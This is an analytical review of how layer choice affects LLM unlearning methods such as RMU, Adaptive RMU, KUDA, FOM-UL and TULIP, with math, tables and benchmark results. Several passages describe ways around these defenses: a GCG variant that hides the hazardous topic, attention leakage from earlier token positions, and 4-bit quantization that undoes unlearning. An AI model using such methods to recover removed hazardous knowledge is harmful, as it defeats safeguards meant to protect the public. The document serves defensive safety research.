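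### Noise sensitivity

To work out how large $c$ should be at each layer, Huu-Tien and colleagues use noise sensitivity, which measures how much noise in the input of a block of layers changes its output. For a block $g$ and a noise vector $\boldsymbol{\xi}$, it is

$$\Phi = \frac{\|g(\hat{h} + \boldsymbol{\xi}) - g(\hat{h})\|^2}{\|g(\hat{h})\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the average hidden state over the forget set. With a fixed noise vector, they found lower values in deeper layers of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They conclude that early layers need only a small $c$, while later layers need a larger one to scramble the output by the same amount.

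They then treat RMU itself as a disturbance of this kind, with $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ as the move from $\hat{h}$ to the target, and solve for the $c$ that minimizes $\Phi$ under a linear approximation:

$$c = \frac{\|\mathbf{J}(\hat{h} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon})\|}{\|\mathbf{J}\mathbf{u}\|}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{u},\, \mathbf{J}(\hat{h} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big)$$

From this they infer that hidden states align more closely with $\mathbf{u}$ as $c$ increases. This matches their measurements, in which the cosine similarity between the two peaked at about 1 at high values of $c$. But the derivation is a weak explanation for the alignment, because minimizing $\Phi$ keeps the output of $g$ as close as possible to its original value, which is the opposite of forgetting. Simple geometry explains the alignment just as well, since the sum of two vectors points mostly along the longer one. Raising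 $c$ also lowered MMLU accuracy significantly, so designers can't simply make it very large.

The fall in $\Phi$ may also have little to do with the layers themselves. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, define noise sensitivity with noise that scales with the length of the input:

$$\psi(M, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{\|M(x + \eta\|x\|) - M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right]$$

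Here $M$ is the block, $x$ is its input and $\eta$ is a random noise vector. With fixed noise, longer inputs alone lower $\Phi$. For example, if a block passes its input through unchanged and the noise has length 1, $\Phi$ is 1/4 for an input of length 2 and 1/400 for an input of length 20. The scaled version gives the same value in both cases.

Some networks damp noise even when it is scaled to the length of a layer's input. Arora and colleagues injected noise 10% as long as a layer's input into VGG-19, an image classifier, and its effect shrank rapidly in later layers. The measurements on language models don't separate such damping from the growth of the hidden states.

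### Hidden states outgrow the target

That growth follows from the design of the residual stream. If $F_0, F_1, \dots$ are the vectors that make up the running sum, including the embedding, then

$$\|h\|^2 = \sum_i \|F_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} F_i \cdot F_j$$

If the vectors are unrelated, the second term averages out to zero and the length grows with the square root of the number of layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that for outputs of length 1, the expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$. Growth is faster if layers write in directions already present. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), it can be roughly linear early in training, and only outputs that systematically oppose the stream would prevent it. Measurements in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026)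 also show that the variance of layer outputs accumulates with depth.

Huu-Tien and colleagues fixed RMU's target norm $c$ at 6.5 and varied its loss layer in Zephyr-7B from layer 3 to layer 31. At layers 3 to 10, the norms of hidden states on hazardous text started below 6.5 and grew toward it during training, and the forget loss converged. From layer 11 upward, the norms started above 6.5 and did not change, and the loss did not converge. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy effectively only at layers 3 to 10.

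This suggests a rule: the target should be longer than the state it replaces. No single $c$ suits every layer, because a value large enough for the last layers would be enormous at the early ones. Adaptive RMU therefore sets the length separately for each text $x$, as a multiple $\beta$ of the state's original length:

$$c(x) = \beta\,\|h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Substituting this into RMU's forget loss gives

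$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big\|h_{\text{updated}}(x) - \beta\,\|h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|\,\mathbf{u}\Big\|_2^2$$

The retain loss stays the same. The length has to come from the frozen copy of the model, because otherwise the model could bring the forget loss to zero by shrinking every hazardous state to zero. The frozen lengths don't change, so they can be stored after the first pass, and the method needs no more compute than RMU. Huu-Tien and colleagues still had to choose $\beta$ by hand; they tried 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5.

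To illustrate the effect of the change with invented numbers, suppose that hazardous states have length 2 at an early layer and 20 at a deep one, and that they start at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$. Suppose also that the trained layers only add the target vector to the existing states.

| Method | State length | Target length | Loss at the start | Loss after adding the target | Loss removed | Change in direction |
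|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, $c = 6.5$ | 2 | 6.5 | 46.25 | 4 | 91% | 73° |
| RMU, $c = 6.5$ | 20 | 6.5 | 442.25 | 400 | 10% | 18° |
| Adaptive RMU, $\beta = 5$ | 2 | 10 | 104 | 4 | 96% | 79° |
| Adaptive RMU, $\beta = 5$ | 20 | 100 | 10,400 | 400 | 96% | 79° |

Each later layer normalizes its input, so the change in direction matters more than the change in length. RMU turns the state most of the way toward $\mathbf{u}$ at the early layer but by only 18 degrees at the deep layer, so the layers above it receive a state close to the original. Adaptive RMU has the same relative effect at both depths.

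### What keeps a long state long

The norm explanation is incomplete. The gradient of RMU's squared error with respect to the hidden state is $2(h - c\mathbf{u})$, so gradient descent pushes the state straight toward the target, whether the state has to grow or shrink. The loss does not prevent a state of length 20 from shrinking to 6.5.

Distance alone can't be the obstacle either. In the example, the deep state is about 21 from RMU's target and about 102 from Adaptive RMU's, yet Adaptive RMU works better at later layers. Two other causes seem plausible. Both are inferences from the training setup, because Huu-Tien and colleagues never varied the number of trained layers (three) or the retain weight $\alpha$ (1200).

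The first explanation is that three layers may be unable to cancel what all the earlier ones added to the residual stream. When the loss is applied at layer 28, layers 26 to 28 could shrink the stream only by adding nearly the negative of everything added before them, which differs for every token. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* estimates that a layer can overwrite the stream only if its output has about the same norm as the stream. Late layers' outputs are normally much smaller. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers.

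Normalization makes precise cancellation even harder, because it removes the length of the state from each layer's input. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out, a layer can match that length only on average across tokens, so it overshoots on some and undershoots on others. Adding the target is much simpler, since nearly the same vector works for every hazardous token.

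Some evidence suggests that RMU works mostly by adding a vector to the residual stream. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the method as flooding the stream with "junk" on hazardous topics. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence but not all of its hazardous knowledge, so RMU must also do something else.

The second possible cause is the retain weight. If training moves the states on harmless text by a distance $d$, the retain term adds $1200\,d^2$ to the loss. Adding RMU's target to the states on hazardous text lowers the loss by $c^2$, which is 42.25 at any depth in the example. The two amounts are equal when $d$ is about 0.19. That is 9% of the length of an early state but less than 1% of the length of a deep one, so at the deep layer the change has to leave the states on harmless text almost untouched. With Adaptive RMU, the reduction grows with the square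 of the state's length, so the two amounts are equal when $d$ is 14% of that length at both depths.

At later layers, Adaptive RMU therefore both lengthens the target and gives forgetting more weight relative to retention. Lowering $\alpha$ at a deep layer while keeping $c$ at 6.5 would test the second effect. Training every layer up to the loss layer would test whether cancellation is the problem.

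Longer targets also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary questions that contain a term from the forget set, which is a separate argument for early layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy was 19.0% lower than the original model's after RMU and 30.2% lower after Adaptive RMU. In the paper's analysis, a term from the forget set adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states, and a longer target makes that noise larger. With the loss layer fixed at 7, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ or $\beta$ rose.

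Deeper layers need a longer target and a larger $\beta$, so Dang and colleagues recommend unlearning at earlier layers. But they kept the layer fixed in this test. A target of length 100 may do no more harm among states of length 20 than a target of length 10 does among states of length 2, since each target is five times as long as the states around it. The argument is stronger for $\beta$, which already accounts for state length.

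### Why prompt searches stall

Huu-Tien and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why GCG failed against RMU in the test by Li and colleagues, even after more than seven hours on one GPU. At each step, GCG uses the gradient of the attacker's loss to shortlist promising token replacements, then tries some of them. For the token at position $i$, represented by the vector $e_i$, the gradient is

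$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top}\nabla_h\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \left(\frac{\partial \boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top}\nabla_h\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

The second step holds because $c\mathbf{u}$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so all the information about which token to change has to pass through $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. As RMU's training becomes more accurate, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ approaches zero, and so does the gradient.

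A small gradient alone doesn't stop GCG, however, because the attack uses the gradient only to rank token replacements, and dividing every entry by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged. The search stalls only if the remaining signal is also too erratic to rank tokens usefully, and treating $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ as random noise already assumes that it is.

Even if the gradient were useless, the knowledge could remain in the weights. For example, a filter could replace the hidden state with $c\mathbf{u}$ whenever the word "virus" appears. The gradient would be exactly zero for any prompt containing the word, but the weights would still hold all the model's knowledge about viruses. A prompt that avoids the word would restore both the gradient and access to that knowledge.

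Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. It also presented ways around each type of obfuscation it identified. Łucki and colleagues similarly adapted GCG to RMU by searching for text to put before a question so that the model would not detect the hazardous topic. This version recovered much of the knowledge.

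The gradient argument also depends on depth, but only indirectly, because it requires the forget loss to converge. At layers where the states keep a larger norm than the target, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is large and depends on the prompt, so GCG should have more gradient signal to exploit.

### Leaks between token positions

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about how far attention spreads a disturbance between token positions under the paper's defense, LAT-ReFT. The paper studies classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, built on language models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. Each classifier predicts from the final hidden state of the last token.

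LAT-ReFT combines latent adversarial training with representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model and trains a small edit to the hidden states at one layer:

$$\Phi_{\mathbf{R}}(h) = h + \mathbf{R}^{\top}(\mathbf{A}h + \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{R}h)$$

The $r$ rows of $\mathbf{R}$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The edit replaces the part of $h$ that lies along them with a learned value and leaves the rest unchanged.

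Suppose an attacker disturbs the states at the last $k$ positions by vectors $\Delta_t$, and the edit repairs only the very last position, $T$. Let $o_T$ be the normal output of an attention head at that position in the next layer, and $\hat{o}_T$ its output under attack with the edit in place. The first theorem gives a lower bound on the difference:

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \ge \left\|\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1}\alpha_t\,\mathbf{V}\Delta_t\right\| - E_{\text{attn}} - E_T$$

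Here $\alpha_t$ is the last position's normal attention weight on position $t$, and $\mathbf{V}$ is the matrix that determines what attention copies from that position. $E_{\text{attn}}$ covers changes in the attention weights, and $E_T$ covers imperfect repair at the last position. For example, if nine unrepaired positions each receive a weight of 0.05, and $\mathbf{V}$ turns every disturbance into the same vector of length 1, the first term is 0.45.

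The bound is informative only if the first term exceeds the other two combined, since otherwise every distance satisfies it. For disturbances that all point the same way, He et al. derive a condition under which the difference grows linearly with the size of the attack, even when the last token is repaired perfectly. The condition is that the attention weights and $\mathbf{V}$ pass on enough of the disturbance relative to how strongly the disturbance shifts the attention weights. This condition uses the smallest attention weight among the unrepaired positions, which may be tiny, so it will not always hold.

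The second theorem covers an edit applied to a window of $N$ positions that includes all the attacked ones. If the edit brings every state in the window to within $\varepsilon$ of its normal value, then

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \le \varepsilon\,\big(B_V + M_V L_{\alpha}(B_Q + N B_K)\big)$$

The constants $B_Q$, $B_K$ and $B_V$ bound the size of the attention head's matrices, $M_V$ bounds the size of the vectors it copies, and $L_\alpha$ bounds how fast the attention weights change. Both theorems assume the $L_\alpha$ bound, which holds only for small disturbances. The second theorem also assumes that the repair succeeds. It bounds the damage for a given $\varepsilon$ but does not show that training can make $\varepsilon$ small.

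Both theorems describe a single step, from the edited layer to the attention in the next one, and neither includes depth. They do not explain why late edits protected the model worst in He and colleagues' layer experiment. On their own, they would even suggest editing late, because after the last layer no attention remains through which information from other positions could reach the last token, the only one the classifier reads. The explanation must therefore lie in how well the edit can repair the states, which the theorems take as given.

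He and colleagues suggest that by the last layers the disturbance has already passed through much of the model, which leaves less room for a low-rank edit to remove it. Part of this follows from the formula for the edit, which cannot change any part of a disturbance outside its $r$ directions:

$$(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{R})\,\Delta_t$$

The paper uses 64 directions, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. If a disturbance spreads into more directions as it moves through the model, an edit limited to 64 directions will miss more of it at later layers. The paper does not prove that this spreading happens, and the spreading would matter less for a defense that can change all the weights.

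The theorems do not cover RMU or circuit breakers, but the same arithmetic suggests a way around those defenses that doesn't depend on depth. The defense may leave hidden states unchanged at positions before the harmful topic becomes recognizable. Attention above the loss layer can then carry information from those positions to later ones, even if the defense works perfectly from that point on.

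## Experiments that vary the layer in unlearning

The norm argument predicts that RMU works best at early layers. Four groups have tested layer choice directly by moving an unlearning method to different layers and measuring how much the model forgets. Their best layers range from layer 3 to the next-to-last layer. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each group moved and how it scored the result.

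### Moving the loss and the trained layers together

Huu-Tien and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep, on Zephyr-7B. They found that RMU with a fixed target length worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 upward. Every run used 500 training steps and Wikitext as the retain set, and the three trained layers shifted with the layer where the loss was applied.

They then repeated the sweep with Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the length of the hidden state. At layer 7, the original choice for this model, both versions worked:

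| Zephyr-7B, loss at layer 7 | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Over layers 11 to 31, accuracy after Adaptive RMU averaged 15.6 points lower than after RMU on biosecurity and 9.6 points lower on cybersecurity. Over layers 3 to 10, the gaps were 13.1 and 3.6 points. The 13.1-point gap is surprisingly large, because RMU is supposed to work at these layers. The biosecurity gap at layer 7 is only 5.1 points, so the average over the other seven early layers must be about 14 points. Layer 7 was therefore a favorable choice for RMU, even within its working range.

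Three more models show how uneven the effect of depth can be. The table gives biosecurity accuracy after Adaptive RMU at a selection of layers:

| Loss layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 26.1% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 65.1% | 26.1% |
| 13 | 26.0% | 65.2% | 37.7% |
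| 17 | 30.3% | 35.5% | 27.4% |
| 21 | 41.0% | 33.7% | 42.0% |
| 25 | 39.2% | 69.6% | 57.5% |
| 31 | 64.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% |

Huu-Tien and colleagues tried Adaptive RMU at 29 layers in three models. Accuracy fell to 35% or less at 14 layers in Yi-6B, 13 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Llama-3-8B, and only layers 6 and 7 brought it below 30% in all three. They describe the method as effective at most layers, but that depends on how low accuracy must fall for a layer to count as effective.

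Some of the variation is probably unrelated to depth. In Yi-6B, accuracy was about 26% with the loss at layer 7 or 9, but 63.3% at layer 8. Unstable training is a more plausible cause than a real property of layer 8, because neighboring runs share two of their three trained layers. With only one result per layer, small differences between layers are weak evidence that depth matters.

The best layer also depends on the topic being unlearned, so a layer tuned on one topic can be a poor choice for another. In Mistral-7B, unlearning at layer 3 lowered biosecurity accuracy to 28.0% but left cybersecurity accuracy at 42.1%, close to the original 44.1%. At layer 22, biosecurity accuracy was 52.0% and cybersecurity accuracy was 27.4%.

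No choice of layer made up for difficult retain data. When Huu-Tien and colleagues replaced Wikitext with ordinary biology and computing texts as the retain set, Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy stayed at 62% or higher at 26 of the 29 layers. It fell at layers 6, 8 and 10, but MMLU accuracy also fell there, to between 29% and 39%. They attribute the failure to overlap in wording between the forget and retain sets. They kept every other setting unchanged, so a different retain weight might have helped.

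They had a similar problem when they tried to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B while keeping the other MMLU subjects. At every layer where accuracy on all three subjects fell below 30%, accuracy on the remaining subjects fell from 58.9% to 45.2% or lower. The retain set was again Wikitext, which had also failed to protect introductory virology.

### Choosing a window by causal effect

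A sweep of this kind requires a separate training run for every layer. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use causal tracing to measure which layers contribute to recalling facts, then apply unlearning to those layers. To do the tracing, they first run the model on a factual prompt and save its activations. They then add noise to the input embeddings and run it again, so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run while restoring one saved activation at a time.

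If restoring the output of one feed-forward network raises the probability of the correct answer, that network probably helped to retrieve the fact. The causal effect of component $m$ at layer $l$ is the average rise:

$$\text{CE}_m^l = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(P^*_{m,l,i} - P^*\big)$$

Here $P^*$ is the probability of the correct answer in the noisy run, and $P^*_{m,l,i}$ is the probability after restoring the component at token $i$. The average covers $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens each. Fang and colleagues computed this average once per model on 1,000 factual statements, which took about two hours for Zephyr-7B. Questions about Harry Potter and BBC news gave similar profiles, with the strongest feed-forward effects in early layers.

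To choose layers from these scores, they list the ten layers with the highest feed-forward scores in order of depth. They start from the middle of that list and move deeper until they reach four consecutive layers, at least three of which are on the list. In their main comparison, this procedure selected layers 6 to 9.

KUDA computes its loss at the top layer of the window and trains only the last matrix of each feed-forward network in that window. The forget loss turns hidden states away from their original direction, much as circuit breakers do. KUDA also projects each update onto directions that hardly affect retain text.

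Fang and colleagues compared layers 6 to 9 with layers 3 to 6, 12 to 15 and 21 to 24. They also tried two wider ranges, 3 to 9, where feed-forward effects dominate, and 14 to 20, where attention effects dominate. The middle and deep ranges did not remove the knowledge effectively. Selections within layers 4 to 9 consistently did well, with only small differences in the balance between forgetting and retention. Fang and colleagues also recommend consecutive layers over scattered ones because, they argue, consecutive layers keep the hidden states coherent from one layer to the next.

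KUDA's loss depends only on direction, so its failure at the deeper windows can't come from a target that is too short, which is the norm explanation for RMU. But a long hidden state is still harder to turn than a short one, because the trained layers have to add a larger vector to change its direction by the same angle. Moving the window also changed the trained layers, the loss layer and the projection at once.

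KUDA's chosen window and the layers trained in RMU, 5 to 7, which Li and colleagues found by searching, have layers 6 and 7 in common. On Zephyr-7B the two methods performed almost identically, with biosecurity accuracy of 29.9% after KUDA and 29.2% after RMU, and MMLU accuracy of 57.1% and 56.9%. KUDA did much better on Qwen3-8B, with 28.4% on biosecurity against RMU's 36.5%, and 68.9% on MMLU against 60.0%. That advantage may not come from the choice of layers, since the methods also differ in their loss and their projection.

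### Changing only the trained layers

FOM-UL, a method from Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, leaves the loss at the model's output and changes only which layers the optimizer may update. It ranks layers by comparing two gradients:

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|_2}{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

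The weights of layer $\ell$ are $\theta^{(\ell)}$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that a small change to the layer would affect the model's predictions strongly on the forget set and less on the retain set. The method starts with a few high-scoring layers and adds the next one whenever the model still reproduces too much of the forget set. Training makes the forget answers less likely, pushes the output on forget prompts away from the original model's, and preserves answers on the retain set.

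Ranjan and colleagues varied the number and position of the trained layers in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, while keeping the training objective the same. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. In the table, memorization measures word overlap with the answers the model should have forgotten, and utility measures overlap with correct answers on the retain set. Both run from 0 to 10. Privacy leakage compares how easily an attacker can tell that the forget set was in the training data when given the unlearned model and when given a model that never saw that set. The ideal is 0, meaning no difference.

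| Trained layers | Number | Memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 1 | 2.35 | 4.20 | 2.85 |
| Two late layers | 2 | 1.90 | 3.40 | 2.89 |
| Middle to late | 4 | 1.42 | 2.55 | 2.91 |
| Mostly middle to late | 8 | 1.30 | 2.18 | 2.90 |
| Early, middle and late | 12 | 1.28 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| Early only | 4 | 4.80 | 7.60 | 2.05 |
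| Chosen automatically by FOM-UL | Varies | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

Training four middle-to-late layers cut memorization from 5.80 to 1.42 and left utility unchanged, while training the first four barely reduced memorization and lowered utility by almost a third. Training a single late layer reduced memorization more than training the first four. Training 12 layers instead of 4 reduced memorization only slightly more and lowered utility somewhat.

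This seems to contradict the RMU and KUDA results, but the training objective may explain the difference. FOM-UL's losses and its memorization score both concern the output. A late layer can make an answer less likely just before the model produces it, even if earlier layers still represent the fact. RMU is meant to disrupt the hidden state well before that point, and it works only if the remaining layers can't recover from the disruption.

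The original Llama-3.2-1B has exactly the same scores on TOFU as on three other datasets, to two decimals and with the same standard deviations. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, which is a reason for some caution about the results. The contrast between early and late layers is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 1.30 and 1.24 is too small.

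### Where an answer forms

Kim and colleagues point out a weakness in causal tracing. If restoring one hidden state makes a model complete "The Space Needle is located in" correctly, that state may already contain "Seattle", or it may only identify the Space Needle and let later layers retrieve the city, which the model had already learned.

Their grafting experiment avoids this by inserting hidden states from the fully trained copy of the model (the target) into the oracle, which never learned about 10 of TOFU's 200 authors. For each token of an answer, the oracle processed the question and the correct answer up to that point. The target's hidden state then replaced the oracle's at the last position, and the oracle's remaining layers finished the computation.

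Without the graft, the oracle could predict 61% of the answer tokens, because grammar and the earlier words of an answer make many tokens easy to guess. Adding the graft, a single vector of 4,096 numbers, raised this to 100%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model produces an answer in two stages. During formation, earlier layers build the answer token into the hidden state. During readout, the remaining layers convert that state into output scores. Because the oracle can perform readout without having been trained on the facts, they argue that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout intact.

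They define the boundary between the stages separately for each token:

$$\ell^\star(x) = \min\Big\{\ell : \arg\max_{v}\big[\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}(h_k(x))\big]_v = t \ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\Big\}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $t$ is the correct next token, and $h_k(x)$ is the target's hidden state after layer $k$. The oracle's remaining layers, $\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}$, score every token $v$. The boundary is therefore the earliest layer where the graft works and also works at every later layer. An isolated success followed by a failure at a later layer doesn't count, because it is more likely to be noise.

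They measured the boundary for the 39% of tokens that the oracle could not predict by itself. The boundary's depth varied so widely that a loss applied at one fixed layer would fall before formation was complete for some tokens and after it for others.

The experiment shows that the grafted state is sufficient to produce the answer, but not that it is necessary. In the target model, attention in later layers can still draw on earlier token positions, whose states also reflect training on the forgotten authors. If unlearning disrupted only the state at the last position, later layers might still retrieve the fact from those earlier positions. A graft into the oracle can't test this possibility, because the oracle's earlier positions never contained the fact.

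Both models also learned TOFU from a few thousand short questions and answers during fine-tuning. A model learns virology from a huge amount of varied text during pretraining, and may assemble that knowledge differently. Repeating the experiment for hazardous knowledge would require an otherwise similar model trained without any of that text.

### A different layer for each input

TULIP, the method that Kim and colleagues built on this result, applies its loss at a layer chosen separately for each token. Developers have no oracle for the true boundary, so TULIP uses the logit lens to estimate it as the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the top prediction. Kim and colleagues compared this estimate with those from two lenses that require training, including the tuned lens. The logit lens was best at separating states before the true boundary from those after it. They suspect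 that a trained lens can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it.

At the estimated boundary $\hat{\ell}$, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\cos^2\big(\phi(h_{\hat{\ell}}(x)),\, w_t\big)\Big]$$

The function $\phi$ is the model's final normalization, and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix that produces the score for token $t$. The loss is zero when the state is orthogonal to that row, so minimizing it removes the single direction that directly promotes the correct answer. A retain loss keeps the states on other text close to their original values at every layer.

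To test whether the choice of layer mattered, Kim and colleagues first applied this loss at one fixed layer for all inputs and varied that layer. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the same 10 authors. Their main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and the oracle in how strongly they prefer wrong answers to a correct one. A higher value means the two models are harder to tell apart.

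With a fixed layer, forget quality peaked near the next-to-last layer but stayed below that of per-input selection. Moving the loss from layer 10 to layer 30 also triples the number of trained layers, so this result does not show that late layers are better places for the loss. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to the additional trained layers. They think the improvement stops because a deep loss also alters the layers that read out answers formed earlier, which conflicts with the retain loss.

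They then shifted the loss a set number of layers before or after each input's estimated boundary. Forget quality was highest with no shift. They interpret this to mean that later layers can rebuild the answer after an intervention before the boundary, and that an intervention after the boundary interferes with readout. This sweep is more informative than the fixed-layer one because moving the loss deeper should have kept helping if only the number of trained layers mattered. Both sweeps used a single random seed.

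In another test, they applied the losses of four existing methods at the layers TULIP selects for each input. Utility here is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on material the model should retain. Each cell gives the method's usual score, then its score with per-input layers.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.088 to 0.394 | 0.942 to 0.937 |
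| SimNPO | 0.003 to 0.112 | 0.875 to 0.940 |
| NPO | 0.394 to 0.545 | 0.859 to 0.945 |
| GradDiff | 0.0000000036 to 0.00012 | 0.797 to 0.944 |

GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, which normally train on the model's output, gained most in utility. This supports the idea that leaving the readout layers unchanged protects general ability. RMU already had high utility, and its forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394.

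That rise is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it also comes from one seed and forget quality varies a lot between seeds. NPO scored 0.394 here but averaged 0.24 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Both of RMU's scores are also above 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant difference, so neither version differs detectably from the oracle by that standard. RMU also normally trains the same three layers for every input, whereas per-input selection spreads its updates over more of the model. The improvement across all four methods is stronger evidence.

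The loss seems to matter at least as much as the layer. With the same per-input layers, TULIP's own loss reached a forget quality of 0.997. TULIP's advantage over RMU also depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP averaged 0.89 over three runs and RMU averaged 0.14. On Llama-3.2-3B with the same forget set, the averages were 0.42 and 0.39.

### Why the best layers differ

| Sweep | What moved | Depth that worked best |
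|---|---|---|
| RMU | Loss layer and three trained layers | 3 to 10 of 32 |
| Adaptive RMU | Loss layer and three trained layers | 6 and 7 most consistently |
| KUDA | Window of trained layers, with the loss at its top | Within 4 to 9 |
| FOM-UL | Trained layers only | Middle to late, of 16 |
| TULIP's loss at a fixed layer | Loss layer and every trained layer below it | Near the next-to-last of 32 |
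| TULIP's loss at a shifted boundary | Loss layer for each input, and the trained layers below it | At the boundary |

No sweep varied the layer where a hidden-state loss is computed while keeping the trained layers fixed. Such a sweep could, for example, always train layers 0 to 7 and compute the loss at layer 7, 12 or 20. Without this test, the good results at layers 4 to 9 could mean that these layers are a good place to disrupt hidden states or that their weights are the most useful to change.

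The methods also have different aims. RMU scrambles the state so that the rest of the network fails, which favors intervening early. TULIP removes one direction that points to the answer, so it can be applied only after that direction has appeared.

The benchmarks also reward different behavior. On WMDP, a model that is completely incoherent on hazardous topics gets a nearly ideal score, because it can only guess. TOFU's forget quality rewards behaving like a model that was never trained on the facts. When Kim and colleagues asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, the oracle gave an invented name, "Anaya Jehangir", and so did the model after TULIP. After RMU, the model still gave the forgotten name, Hina Ameen. On another question, it gave the forgotten name and then produced fragments and strings of numbers. A layer that is good for scrambling may therefore do poorly on TOFU.

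Results also differ between models. Adaptive RMU had an effect at far fewer layers in Llama-3-8B than in Mistral-7B, although both models have 32 layers. Ranjan and colleagues compared layers in a model with 16 layers and about an eighth as many parameters, so their "late" layers may not correspond to late layers in the larger models.

Even the same method gives very different results in different papers. The following scores are all for RMU on Zephyr-7B, whose original biosecurity accuracy is about 64%:

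| Experiment | Retain set | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Wikitext | 31.2% | 57.1% |
| Huu-Tien and colleagues | Wikitext | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | Wikitext | 29.2% | 56.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | Harmless text on related topics | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary biology texts | 45.2% | 51.2% |

Related retain text makes unlearning harder, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since Fang and colleagues still reached 33.2% with it after tuning RMU. The layer is another likely cause. For WMDP, Kim and colleagues tuned RMU only at layers 20 to 25, with target lengths from 2 to 7. Huu-Tien and colleagues had found that RMU with a target length of 6.5 does not work at those layers. TULIP lowered biosecurity accuracy to 37.0%, which is better than this version of RMU, but the experiment doesn't show whether choosing layers per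 input is better than a well-tuned loss at layer 7. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison on TOFU, where they searched layers 5 to 14 and target lengths up to 20.

This weak baseline offers a clue about why RMU fails at deep layers. Kim and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 1, compared with 1200 in the sweep by Huu-Tien and colleagues. With the lower weight, RMU removed a good part of the knowledge at layers 20 to 25, though MMLU fell by almost eight points. This result fits the suggestion that the heavy retain weight, as well as the short target, keeps deep hidden states from changing. The two setups also differed in data and learning rate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

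### Recovery tests on the finished methods

All of these layer comparisons measure forgetting without an attacker. Huu-Tien and colleagues ran no recovery tests on their unlearned models. The other three groups ran recovery tests other than relearning, but only on their finished methods, so their results don't show whether a different layer would have been more robust.

Kim and colleagues tested TULIP with reworded questions, and forget quality fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.81. They also tried quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer values to save memory. Rounding can undo unlearning, because a weight that training moved only slightly may round back to its old value. Forget quality was 0.92 with 8-bit weights but dropped to 0.30 with 4-bit weights. They suspect that changing a single direction is too small an edit to survive coarse rounding.

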